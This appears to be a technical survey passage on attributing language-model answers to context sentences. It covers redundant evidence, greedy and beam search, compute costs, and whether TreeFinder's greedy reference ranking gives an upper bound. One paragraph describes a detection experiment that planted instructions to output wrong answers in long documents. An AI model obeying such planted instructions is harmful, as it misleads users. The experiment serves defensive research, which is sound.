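Other researchers use "necessity" and "sufficiency" for different quantities. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), a feature's necessity is the share of attempts in which changing that feature alone changes the output. Its sufficiency depends on how often the output can still change when that feature stays fixed and all the others vary. Both measures involve changing feature values, whereas Pirenne and colleagues delete text. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues found similar mismatches throughout the literature on explanations, so two papers that report "sufficiency" may have measured different things.

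### Several sets can be equally correct

With a tolerance of 0.15, the three-sentence example has two smallest sufficient sets, $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$. It has one smallest necessary set, $\{s_1, s_2\}$, because the model keeps its answer as long as either copy remains. Requiring a set to be both sufficient and necessary gives $\{s_1, s_2\}$, which seems to resolve the difference by including both copies.

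The full definition does not always identify a unique set of evidence. Suppose someone asks what share of the seats the Red party holds in a two-party parliament, and the context contains three sentences: Red has 40 seats, Blue has 60 seats, and the chamber has 100 seats. Any two of them are enough to work out the answer, 40%, but one alone is not. Suppose also that the model gives this answer a log-probability of −0.1 when it sees two or three of the sentences and −6 otherwise. Every pair then has a sufficiency gap of 0. Its necessity gap is also 0, because removing the pair leaves one sentence, which is no more useful than none. All three pairs therefore satisfy the definition perfectly, and choosing one as the reference set is a convention.

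In models that can be written as logical formulas, each minimal necessary set shares at least one member with every minimal sufficient set, since otherwise removing the necessary set would leave a sufficient set intact. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites a proof of this by Ignatiev and colleagues and adds a result for models in general. If a set stays sufficient whatever else one adds to it, and the tolerance is less than half the total effect of the input, then the set must share at least one member with every necessary set.

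The same reasoning applies to text. If the necessary and sufficient sets did not overlap, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact. The answer's log-probability would then be within one tolerance of both its full-text level and its no-text level. Those levels would be at most two tolerances apart, which contradicts the assumption. In the first example they are 5.9 apart, far more than twice the tolerance of 0.15. If a model can already answer without the text, the levels may be too close for the result to apply.

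The two sets can look very different on a brain scan. The 2024 paper examined a classifier that detects bleeding in CT images. In the scans it shows, the sufficient region covered one or two haemorrhages and never all of them. The necessary region included at least part of every haemorrhage, because the classifier could still detect bleeding from any that remained visible. A doctor who saw only the sufficient region might wrongly think the classifier had missed the other haemorrhages, which were left out because it didn't need them to detect bleeding.

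How much this matters for grading depends on how a method's set is compared with the reference set. If the reference set is $\{s_1\}$ and a method returns $\{s_2\}$, an overlap measure gives the method zero, but both sets have the same combined score of 2.95. Pirenne and colleagues use both kinds of comparison, reporting the scores of each method's top sentences and the positions at which each method ranks the reference sentences. Comparing scores is safer where evidence is redundant, because the result doesn't depend on how the researcher broke a tie.

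### Redundancy in real documents

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this problem arises. One of their documents states that 92% of voters had seen "more mudslinging than in past elections". This figure appears in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34, but the benchmark accepts only the chart on page 7.

For 19.5% of 154 test questions about long PDF documents, a needed fact also appeared outside the annotated evidence. Such copies were far more common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions, or 54%) than in tutorial slides (4%). A language model identified the copies, and two people checked a sample of its work. Most of the errors they found were missed copies. Correcting for the errors raised the rate to between 30% and 33%, although the estimate of missed copies rests on only 15 questions.

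The researchers then took questions with a known copy in the input and covered either the annotated location or every location they had found. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of initially correct answers stayed correct when only the annotated location was covered but not when all the copies were. Covering random areas of the same size changed far fewer answers, 3.7% to 10.1%. The results cover only 25 to 32 questions for each of the four models, and the inputs contained a copy by design, so they show what happens under redundancy but are little guide to how often it happens in ordinary use.

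For these questions, deleting one location would correctly suggest that the model didn't need that location, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model didn't need the fact stated there. Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether the model needed a location or a fact from which copies it read, and point out that covering either copy or both cannot reveal which ones it read. Reference sets built by ablation have the same limit. In the three-sentence example, the measurements are the same whether the model took the answer from $s_1$, from $s_2$ or from both.

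Redundancy also affects methods that delete many sources at random. When the annotated passage had a copy, ContextCite gave it about a third of the score it gave to comparable passages without copies, and its average best rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about as much as a single unrepeated passage, so their total is about right, but ranking them one by one makes them look unimportant.

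Yuan and colleagues recommend listing, for each fact an answer needs, every location that establishes it, and accepting any of them. They rescored 91 systems that cite evidence for their answers. Among the 65 with an original F1 of at least 0.5, crediting equivalent evidence reversed 11.4% of the pairwise rankings. The original scoring had favoured systems that cite every copy over systems that cite one. A benchmark can also avoid the problem by discarding difficult questions. DocAttriBench, which selects evidence by covering one region at a time, kept 78 of the 115 questions whose evidence had no copies, but only 11 of the 30 whose evidence did.

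A model's memory acts like another copy of the evidence, but deleting passages can't remove it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value, and from the passages if it gave the false one.

Leave-one-out scores separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is to be expected with redundant evidence, since another passage or the model's memory can supply a deleted value.

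### Weighting necessity against sufficiency

The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for an incomplete set of copies. In the three-sentence example, $\{s_1\}$ scores $0.1 + 5.7\alpha$, which is 0.1 when only sufficiency counts ($\alpha = 0$) and 5.8 when only necessity counts ($\alpha = 1$). Pirenne and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25 when TreeFinder searches for evidence and to 0.5 when they evaluate groups of sentences. They report that the two gaps can differ by an order of magnitude, so a weight that looks balanced may leave one gap with almost no influence on the score. They suggest normalising the scores at each stage of the search as a possible remedy.

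In the tests, a weight of 0.25 ranked the reference sentences higher than weights of 0 or 1 did. The advantage over sufficiency alone was small on HotpotQA and on LooGLE's questions with scattered evidence. Dropping necessity made the search twice as fast on HotpotQA and eight times as fast on those LooGLE questions. On LongBench-v2, another collection of questions about long texts, the search needed both necessity and sufficiency.

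*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses a similar weighted sum, but its $\alpha$ is the weight on sufficiency, so the scale is reversed. In two tests with ten input features, the best set changed with the weight, and how it changed depended on the maximum set size. Any published definition of a reference set therefore has to state the weight.

Subhash and colleagues argue that the properties an explanation needs depend on its use, which offers some basis for choosing between sufficiency and necessity. Someone checking a fact may need only one sentence that was enough for the model, which favours sufficiency. Necessity matters more for removing a malicious instruction from a document, because every copy must be found and the model may obey any that remain. Weighting the two equally is easy to compute but fits neither purpose.

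### Tolerances and the size of a source

A sufficiency tolerance of $\varepsilon$ means that the chosen sources must preserve at least a fraction $e^{-\varepsilon}$ of the answer's probability. Neither the text nor the model determines the right tolerance, and the choice can change the smallest sufficient set. In the three-sentence example, a tolerance of 0.15 allows the probability to fall by about 14%, and one copy is sufficient. A tolerance of 0.05 allows a fall of about 5%, and the smallest sufficient set contains both copies.

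No single tolerance suits every dataset either. On HotpotQA, the average gaps that Pirenne and colleagues plot stay within about 0.02 of zero, while average necessity gaps on LongBench-v2 reach nearly 0.2. A tolerance of 0.1 would accept a typical set on HotpotQA whichever method chose it.

Answer length also matters. In a long answer, small shifts at many tokens can add up to a large gap and may obscure the shift at the one token that depended on the text. Abbas and colleagues found a related effect when they contrasted the model's predictions with and without the passages. The contrast separated memory from context with an average AUROC of 0.79 when measured at the disputed value, while two versions measured over the whole sentence reached 0.67 and 0.70.

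The smallest set also depends on what counts as one source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow a source to be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word, depending on the application. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are in the same paragraph, deleting the whole paragraph removes both at once, so their redundancy no longer lowers the leave-one-out score, which rises from 0.1 to 5.9. But the result no longer shows which sentence carried the fact. When sources are sentences, three facts count as one source if they share a sentence and as three if each has its own, so the same information can produce reference sets of different sizes.

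### Evidence against the answer

So far every source has either helped the answer or had no effect. Suppose we add a sentence $s_5$ that points to a different answer to the original three sentences. The full text now gives a log-probability of −1.1, the text without $s_5$ still gives −0.1, and $s_3$ and $s_5$ together give −8, which is worse than no text. For $\{s_1, s_2\}$, the sufficiency gap is −1 and the necessity gap is −2, for a combined score of −1.5. The pair now scores better than the full context because leaving out $s_5$ improves the score.

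Negative gaps occur in practice. On BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues measured a sufficiency of −0.154 for the words LIME selected, meaning that the classifier was more confident with those words alone than with the whole passage. Negative gaps also allow a set to get a good combined score while badly failing one of the two conditions, because a gap of 2 and a gap of −2 average to 0.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* avoids this by measuring distances, which are never negative. With distances, $\{s_1, s_2\}$ would fail because it makes the answer more likely than the full text does. The smallest acceptable set would be $\{s_1, s_2, s_5\}$, which reproduces the original −1.1. This set explains the model's level of confidence, including why it wasn't higher. The one-sided version identifies only what supported the answer, which is closer to what most readers expect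 from a citation.

Among the score-based measures, the top-$k$ drop does not reward a method for finding $s_5$, because removing $s_5$ makes the answer more likely. The linear datamodeling score does reward it, provided the method gives $s_5$ a negative value. Some words count against a prediction, such as "cursory" in an otherwise favourable review. To handle them, Zhou and Shah shift all the scores so that as many signs as possible match the effect of deleting each word alone.

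A negative sufficiency gap can also appear without any counter-evidence. Pirenne and colleagues note that a model may miss an important fact in a long context and then use it once most of the text is removed. The sentence stating that fact doesn't belong in the reference set by their definition, because the model didn't use it when it produced the answer, but the one-sided tolerance can still allow it to be included.

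## Building a reference set by greedy search

The definition of a reference set doesn't include a way to find one. Trying every set of sources would always work, but a context of $n$ sources has $2^n$ subsets. That is about 1.1 trillion for 40 sentences, the median length of the HotpotQA contexts that Pirenne and colleagues used. For 470 sentences, close to the median for their longer texts from LooGLE and LongBench-v2, it is about $3 \times 10^{141}$. Considering only sets of exactly five sentences still leaves 658,008 candidates for the shorter context and 187 billion for the longer one.

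A better exact algorithm probably wouldn't help in general. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) state in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* that finding the smallest set of input tokens from which a model makes the same prediction is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a quick method, including set cover, the task of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Vafa and colleagues modelled their search on a standard approximation for set cover, which repeatedly takes whichever set adds the most new items.

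Researchers therefore use procedures that need less computation, which differ mainly in how often they remeasure a source's effect as the chosen set changes. To compare them, suppose an answer depends on two facts. Sentences $a_1$ and $a_2$ both state the first fact, and sentence $b$ states the second. The model gives the answer a log-probability of −6 with neither fact, −3 with only the first, −4 with only the second and −0.1 with both. A good pair therefore contains $b$ and either $a_1$ or $a_2$.

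### Scoring each source once

The procedure that needs the least compute scores every source once and takes the $k$ highest. If the model sees one source at a time, this takes $n$ calls (runs of the model on one input). Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), who introduced the coarse-to-fine method TracLLM, call this single text contribution. They point out that it fails when an answer requires reasoning over several texts. If one sentence states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither sentence alone gives the model much reason to answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

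The procedure works well when one text is enough. Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction to output a wrong answer at five random places in each of 300 long documents, and tested whether each method could find the affected 100-word passages. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% to 98% of the passages that single-text scoring chose contained part of the instruction, depending on the document collection. TracLLM's precision was at most one percentage point higher, but it took six to eleven minutes per document, compared with about five seconds for single-text scoring. Leave-one-out, which also scores each source once, had a precision of 17% to 21%, presumably because four copies of the instruction remained whenever it deleted one.

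Sources with high individual scores can make a poor set. In the example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are copies that each give −3 alone, while $b$ gives −4. The top two sources are therefore the copies, which together still give only −3. Leave-one-out ranks $b$ first, with a score of 2.9, but it gives both copies a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant sentence.

### Adding sources one at a time

Forward addition starts with an empty set. At each step, it adds the source that makes the answer most probable when combined with those already in the set. It never removes a source. In the example, it takes $a_1$ and then $b$, because $a_2$ adds nothing once $a_1$ is in the set.

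Vafa and colleagues illustrate one step of the search with a model that must predict the word "bark" from a set that so far contains only "dogs". Adding "The" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "and" gives 0.03, "hungry" gives 0.13 and "loud" gives 0.41. The search adds "loud" and then scores all the remaining words again.

Choosing $k$ sources takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + (n-k+1)$ calls. For five sentences, that is 190 calls with a context of 40 sentences and 2,340 with a context of 470. Testing only a random sample of the remaining candidates at each step reduces the number. *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026), which uses forward addition to find out how much of an image a model can do without, describes this shortcut and another for sets that must serve many questions at once. The second shortcut tests every candidate on a random sample of the questions. Its estimates are correct on average,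 but noise can lead the search to choose a different candidate than it would using all the questions.

### Removing sources one at a time

Backward elimination starts with all the sources and repeatedly deletes the one whose removal lowers the log-probability least. In the example, deleting either copy of the first fact doesn't change the log-probability, while deleting $b$ lowers it by 2.9. The search therefore deletes one copy and keeps the other copy and $b$.

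In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used this procedure, which they call input reduction, to study how models behave as words are removed. They repeatedly deleted the least important word as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They worked on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about a picture (VQA). They deleted words only from the question or, in SNLI, from the second sentence.

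One of their examples shows why the search has to rescore the remaining words after every deletion. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important remaining word after one deletion and the least important after the next.

This rescoring takes 805 model calls to reduce 40 sentences to five, and 110,670 to reduce 470 to five. Feng and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using gradients. One forward and one backward pass through the network estimate every word's importance, and they report that this selected the same words for deletion as testing each word separately.

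To make the inputs as short as possible, they also kept up to five partly reduced versions of each at a time instead of one. The inputs shrank to an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Most of the reduced inputs made no sense to people, although the models still gave their original predictions.

### Beam search over orderings

Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once, and the number kept is the beam size. Zhou and Shah used it to look for a ranking of all the words in an input instead of a single set. Their objective was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every cut-off in the ranking. An input of $L$ words has $L!$ rankings, which is about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for 19 words, the average length of their test sentences.

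The search is possible because the target is a sum with one term for each cut-off. Once the top three places are filled, the first three terms are known, however the remaining words are ordered. The algorithm starts by trying each word in first place. With a beam size of $B$, it keeps the $B$ best partial rankings, extends each by every word not yet ranked, and again keeps the $B$ best. With a beam size of 1, this is forward addition continued until every word has a place.

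Zhou and Shah tested it on a RoBERTa classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam size 1 | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Beam search, beam size 100 | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | not reported |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 | not reported |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | not reported |

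Beam search beats LIME, as expected, because it optimises the score in the table. More surprisingly, its simplest version beats LIME in less than a tenth of the time. Leave-one-out also ranks words by deleting them, but it measures each word only once and scores far lower.

Widening the beam from 1 to 100 took more than eleven times as long and raised the score by only 0.023. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.717 to 0.740, and sufficiency stayed at 0.020. Zhou and Shah describe the improvement beyond ten beams as meagre. But the test used short sentences with only two possible labels, and a wider search may help more when a question requires facts from distant parts of a long document.

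### What each search costs

The table below gives the number of calls for one question. Most rows assume one call per candidate, which is enough to measure either sufficiency or necessity. Backward elimination with gradients needs only one call per deletion, because it scores all the remaining sources at once. A search that measures both sufficiency and necessity needs about twice as many calls. The rows for beam search already count the calls for both measures, because its target includes both.

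| Procedure | 40 sentences | 470 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $3 \times 10^{141}$ |
| Every set of five | 658,008 | $1.9 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Each source once | 40 | 470 |
| Forward addition to five | 190 | 2,340 |
| Backward elimination to five | 805 | 110,670 |
| Backward elimination with gradients | 35 | 465 |
| Full ranking, beam size 1 | 1,640 | 221,370 |
| Full ranking, beam size 100 | about 151,000 | about 22 million |

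The figures for 100 beams are maximums, because different rankings often lead to the same set of sentences and a program that stores earlier results can skip the repeats. Each step of gradient-based elimination also needs a backward pass through the network, so it takes more compute than an ordinary call.

Calls also differ in cost. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the work in one call grows roughly with the square of the input's length. Forward addition that measures only sufficiency gives the model very short inputs. At the step that chooses the $m$-th token from a text of $t$ tokens, it makes about $t$ calls with $m$ tokens each, so the total work is roughly

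$$t\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + m^2) \approx \frac{m^3 t}{3}.$$

For 10 tokens from a text of 1,000, that comes to about 385,000 units, compared with a million for processing the full text once. Vafa and colleagues took an average of 0.30 seconds to build each set this way. Passing in the full text and masking the unwanted tokens took 1.22 seconds. Exhaustive search took over a minute, even though they timed it only on examples whose smallest set had at most six tokens.

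Measuring necessity doesn't have this advantage, because the model has to process everything except the chosen sources. Backward elimination has the same problem at the start, when almost all of the text remains.

### Greedy sets for language models and translation

Vafa and colleagues tested forward addition in the most detail. For each word that a model generates, they looked for a "rationale", the smallest set of earlier tokens that still makes that word the model's most probable next token. The search stops as soon as the current set meets this condition, and it always ends because the full text meets the condition.

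This condition is looser than requiring a small sufficiency gap. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the full text and 0.3 with the rationale, the rationale still qualifies as long as no other token is more probable, even though the sufficiency gap is 1.1. The condition also doesn't require the rationale to be necessary, so a second copy of the evidence can remain outside it.

They compared the search with six ways of ranking tokens. Three use gradients: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the token's embedding, and Integrated Gradients. The other three use attention: the weights from the last layer, the average over all layers, and attention rollout, which traces the weights through successive layers. For each ranking, they added tokens from the top until the model made the right prediction. All the methods used the same models, which had been briefly fine-tuned on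 incomplete text.

The first test used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and 175 short passages built from templates. In one passage, a traveller lands in Japan, falls asleep, and is later "staying in the capital", which the model completes with "Tokyo". A sentence in between, about a dream, is irrelevant to the answer. For 40 passages whose smallest rationale had at most six tokens, the researchers also found that rationale by exhaustive search.

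In the second test, GPT-2 predicted the last word of 107 story passages from the Lambada collection. To create human rationales, one person ranked the most informative words and another saw them one at a time until guessing the last word. The words shown by then formed the rationale, which averaged 6.0 words. For translation, the researchers used 500 sentence pairs in which people had marked the German and English words that correspond. They compared these human alignments with the source words in each rationale.

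| Method | Templates: tokens | Templates: multiple of smallest size | Lambada: tokens | Lambada: F1 with people | Translation: tokens | Translation: F1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 4.1 | 60.2 | 0.22 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Gradient times embedding | 38.0 | 7.4 | 68.3 | 0.21 | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 62.8 | 0.21 | 11.3 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 73.9 | 0.19 | – | – |
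| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 54.6 | 0.25 | 10.8 | 0.15 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 48.7 | 0.28 | 10.7 | 0.15 |
| Forward addition | 7.1 | 1.2 | 17.9 | 0.35 | 4.9 | 0.24 |

Forward addition gave by far the shortest rationales. Where the researchers could check, they averaged 1.2 times the smallest possible size. This is good evidence that the search works on easy cases, but it doesn't cover passages that need more than six tokens, which took too much computation to search exhaustively. The comparison with the other methods is also somewhat uneven, because forward addition tests candidates against the model's prediction at every step, while the other methods fix their rankings in advance.

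The greedy rationales were also the closest to the human ones, largely because forward addition completed a sufficient set with few extra words. A set of 49 tokens consists mostly of words that nobody marked, even if its first few choices were good. But Vafa and colleagues note that if every method stops after five tokens on Lambada, attention averaged over all layers agrees better with people than forward addition does. In translation, the first source word chosen by averaged attention also matched the human alignment slightly more often than forward addition's first choice (66% against 64%).

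The distractor sentences provide a check that doesn't depend on human annotations. In the templates, 43% of greedy rationales contained no word from the irrelevant sentence, compared with at most 13% for any other method. The remaining 57% of greedy rationales included such a word, even though a sufficient set without one existed, since the model made the same prediction when the researchers left out the whole sentence. This can happen because the search objective counts tokens regardless of their meaning.

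Vafa and colleagues ran a similar check for translation by joining unrelated sentence pairs, so that no word in one translation should depend on the other pair. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 source tokens from the wrong pair. The next best method on this measure, gradient size, averaged 0.40, although slightly fewer of its rationales contained any such token (6%, compared with 9% for greedy rationales).

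### The TreeFinder evaluation

Pirenne and colleagues' preprint on TreeFinder applies a reference ranking to a model that answers from a supplied text. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on HotpotQA, LongBench-v2 and two parts of LooGLE, one with the evidence for each question close together and one with it scattered. They cut the long texts to at most 20,000 tokens and used up to a thousand questions per dataset.

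TreeFinder divides the context into about six chunks of similar length. It computes a combined necessity and sufficiency score for each chunk, keeps the best three, divides them into smaller chunks and repeats the process until each chunk is a single sentence. Scoring a chunk takes two model calls, one with the chunk alone and one with the rest of the context. TracLLM also narrows down from groups to single texts, but it estimates Shapley values for the groups and permanently deletes the groups it rejects. TreeFinder leaves rejected text in place when it measures necessity, because deleting it would change what the scores measure.

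Average calls and times per question were as follows.

| Dataset and median length | TreeFinder | ContextCite | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 40 sentences | 46.9 calls, 5.72 s | 32 calls, 5.84 s | 293.3 calls, 25.6 s |
| LooGLE, evidence close together, 471 sentences | 97.4 calls, 81.4 s | 100 calls, 91.1 s | 616.9 calls, 183.8 s |
| LooGLE, evidence scattered, 471 sentences | 97.1 calls, 79.6 s | 100 calls, 89.9 s | 611.9 calls, 178.3 s |
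| LongBench-v2, 484 sentences | 98.9 calls, 82.4 s | 100 calls, 86.8 s | 615.1 calls, 178.8 s |

On HotpotQA, TreeFinder made almost 50% more calls than ContextCite in about the same time. Pirenne and colleagues explain that calls with only a small chunk take so little time that about half of the calls account for nearly all of the computing time.

One of the two main ways Pirenne and colleagues graded the methods was to take each method's top one to five sentences as a group and compute the combined score with equal weights. By this measure, no method was best on every dataset. On HotpotQA, ContextCite and TracLLM had better first sentences, but TreeFinder did better as the groups grew. On LooGLE questions with the evidence close together, TracLLM was consistently best, and its group of four reached the reference value for sufficiency. When the evidence was scattered, TreeFinder had a slight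 advantage in necessity and TracLLM a clear one in sufficiency. On LongBench-v2, the error bars for necessity were too wide to support a conclusion, and TreeFinder's sufficiency was worse at first but soon matched that of the others. They conclude that TracLLM is slower but generally comes closer to the reference values.

The other measure is the median position at which each method places the first five sentences of the reference ranking. It can't be computed for TracLLM because TracLLM doesn't score every sentence. TreeFinder tended to miss the top reference sentence but almost always placed the next four higher than ContextCite did.

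How much those four sentences matter depends on the dataset. The median number of human-marked supporting sentences is two on HotpotQA, one on LooGLE questions whose evidence is close together, and three on LooGLE questions whose evidence is scattered. Pirenne and colleagues accept that one could treat the difference in ranking as relevant only on the scattered questions, but they reply that a model can depend on more sentences than those that support the answer.

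Giving ContextCite more ablations, 50 on HotpotQA and 100 on the longer texts, did not significantly improve its ranking, but 100 ablations are still few for 471 sentences. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the causes of statements in long conversations, describes a milder version of this problem. With 64 ablations and a median of 77 sentences, ContextCite's regression has more unknown weights than measurements, and it returns only a few non-zero weights. Because most sentences are left at zero, ContextCite has little basis for ordering the third, fourth and fifth most important.

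### How the "Ground Truth" ranking was built

The main text of the TreeFinder paper calls the reference ranking "Ground Truth" and describes it as a greedy approach that gives an upper bound. According to the appendix, Pirenne and colleagues computed the combined score of each sentence individually and sorted the sentences by that score. This is greedy only in the loose sense of taking the best-scoring sentences first, because a sentence's score doesn't depend on which sentences were already chosen, as it would in a step-by-step greedy search. The top five therefore have the best individual scores but may not be the best group of five.

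Because the score includes necessity, the ranking uses more information than single-text scoring. In the example with two facts, it would correctly put $b$ first, since $b$ has no copy and the answer gets worse without it. But each measurement still uses either one sentence alone or the full text without that sentence, so none tests the joint effect of two particular sentences unless they are the only ones in the context.

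The weight on necessity is also uncertain. The appendix gives equal weights for the ranking, but the caption of the figure comparing positions gives necessity a weight of 0.25. The choice of weight could change which sentences count as the top five.

Scoring every sentence this way takes $2n + 2$ calls, or 82 for a HotpotQA context of median length. On texts that short, TreeFinder saves less than half of the calls needed to compute the reference ranking directly. On the LooGLE texts, the reference ranking takes 944 calls, almost ten times as many as TreeFinder.

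Forward addition with the same combined score would take 382 calls to choose five sentences on HotpotQA and 4,692 on LooGLE. At TreeFinder's average speed on LooGLE, about 0.8 seconds per call, the LooGLE search would take roughly an hour per question, compared with 13 minutes for scoring each sentence once. An hour per question is too slow for a thousand questions on modest hardware but feasible for a sample of fifty.

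### Reference sets in other recent work

Reference sets found by search do not seem to have become standard. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score as the existing measures of context attribution. Both test a method's scores directly against ablations, without first choosing a correct set. Qian and colleagues graded attribution methods for agents against human labels.

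*MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, comes closer to a reference built from the model. It compares each method's ranking with the ranking from full Shapley values, and separately compares the top sources with human labels. Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for a short list of retrieved documents but not for hundreds of sentences. They also divide credit among all the sources and don't identify a smallest set.

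Outside context attribution, *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) searches for the fewest groups of evidence whose removal changes a model's decision. Its default search is greedy. The paper measures how often this search removes more than necessary by comparing its results with exhaustive search on small inputs and beam search on larger ones.

A similar check would be feasible for short contexts. Most HotpotQA questions need only a few supporting sentences, and a 40-sentence context has 10,700 non-empty sets of three or fewer sentences, compared with 17 million for a 470-sentence context.

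## Whether greedy search gives an upper bound

Pirenne and colleagues call their reference ranking an upper bound "since this is a greedy approach". Lower scores are better on their metric, so the claim means that no group of sentences can have a lower combined score than the reference group of the same size. A method's distance from the reference would then show how much it could still improve. But if the claim is false, a method can be penalized for finding better evidence than the reference contains.

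Greedy search gives an upper bound for a single sentence. It scores every sentence in the context and picks the best one first, so no other sentence can do better on that score for the same answer. But the score is the average of two gaps, so another sentence can have a lower sufficiency gap or a lower necessity gap. The paper also plots each gap separately, and the bound may not hold in those plots.

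Greedy search isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound when the set has two or more sentences. The best possible score is at least as good as the greedy set's score, but it can be better, and a rival method may find a set that attains it.

### A counterexample with four sentences

Suppose someone asks what share of the seats the Red party holds, and the answer is 23%. The context has four sentences:

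- $d_1$: Red holds more than a tenth and less than a third of the seats.
- $d_2$: The same statement in other words.
- $t_1$: Red has 46 seats.
- $t_2$: The chamber has 200 seats.

The model gives the answer a log-probability of −0.1 (about 90%) if its input includes both $t_1$ and $t_2$. Otherwise it gives −3 (about 5%) if the input includes at least one of the $d$ sentences, which narrow the range, and −6 (about 0.25%) if it includes none of them.

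| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined score at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{d_1\}$ or $\{d_2\}$ | 2.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| $\{t_1\}$ or $\{t_2\}$ | 5.9 | 3 | 4.45 |
| $\{d_1, d_2\}$ | 2.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| $\{d_1, t_1\}$ | 2.9 | 3 | 2.95 |
| $\{t_1, t_2\}$ | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Scoring each sentence individually, as Pirenne and colleagues did, ranks $d_1$ and $d_2$ first. Together they score 4.4, no better than either alone, because $d_2$ repeats $d_1$. A step-by-step greedy search also starts with $d_1$, but then adds $t_1$ because $d_2$ contributes nothing more, for a score of 2.95. The best pair, $\{t_1, t_2\}$, scores 1.5. The greedy search can't reach that pair with two sentences because it never drops $d_1$.

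The example doesn't depend on the small difference between 4.4 and 4.45. If the $d$ sentences raised the log-probability to −2 instead of −3, each $d$ sentence would score 3.9 alone and each $t$ sentence 4.95. The best pair would still beat the greedy one, 2.0 to 2.95.

In the original example, even leave-one-out beats both greedy procedures. Deleting $t_1$ or $t_2$ lowers the log-probability by 2.9, and deleting $d_1$ or $d_2$ changes nothing, so leave-one-out returns $\{t_1, t_2\}$. But it would do badly on the other measure that Pirenne and colleagues report, which is where a method ranks the reference sentences. If the reference sentences are $d_1$ and $d_2$, leave-one-out gives them the worst possible ranks, third and fourth out of four.

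This often happens with questions that take two steps. Neither the number of Red's seats nor the size of the chamber helps the model work out Red's share until it has both, while a vague remark about the share helps a little on its own. The same can happen when a question requires a comparison or a sum.

Step-by-step search misses the pair less often when one of the two sentences names the answer. Suppose $t_2$ alone also raised the log-probability to −3. It would then have the best individual score, 2.95, so step-by-step search would select it first and then add $t_1$. Individual scoring would still fail, because it would pair $t_2$ with one of the $d$ sentences. Step-by-step search is therefore the better procedure, but neither gives a bound.

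### The classical guarantee

A well-known result limits how far greedy search can fall short. It applies to a gain, a quantity where higher is better and the empty set scores 0. For the combined score, the gain of a set $r$ is $g(r) = a(\emptyset) - a(r)$, its improvement over the empty set.

The result needs two conditions. The gain must be monotone, which means that adding a source never lowers it. It must also be submodular, which means that a source adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing it:

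$$g(A \cup \{i\}) - g(A) \;\ge\; g(B \cup \{i\}) - g(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } i \notin B.$$

A submodular function has diminishing returns. Copies of the same fact behave this way when only sufficiency counts, because the first copy helps and the others add little.

Suppose that the best set has $k$ sources. At any step, adding all of them to the greedy set would bring its gain at least up to the optimum. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must close $1/k$ of the remaining distance by itself, and greedy search takes a source that is at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the distance, and after $k$ steps

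$$g(\text{greedy}) \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] g(\text{best}) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) g(\text{best}).$$

The last factor is about 0.63, so 1.58 times the greedy gain is an upper bound on the best gain. The greedy gain itself is a lower bound.

The argument relies on rescoring the remaining sentences after each choice, so it doesn't apply to a ranking by individual scores. Under the same conditions, the first $k$ sentences of such a ranking are guaranteed only $1/k$ of the best gain. If the five highest-scoring sentences all state the same fact, and four others each state a different fact of nearly equal value, the top five provide about a fifth of the gain from one of them plus the four others.

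Even where the guarantee applies, it is too loose for comparing attribution methods. Suppose the empty set scores 6 and a greedy group of five sentences scores 0.02, a gain of 5.98. With five sources, greedy search is guaranteed only 0.67 of the best gain, so the best gain could be as high as 8.9, which would mean a score of −2.9. That is about 2.9 below the greedy score, while the average scores that Pirenne and colleagues plot for HotpotQA differ by a few hundredths at most.

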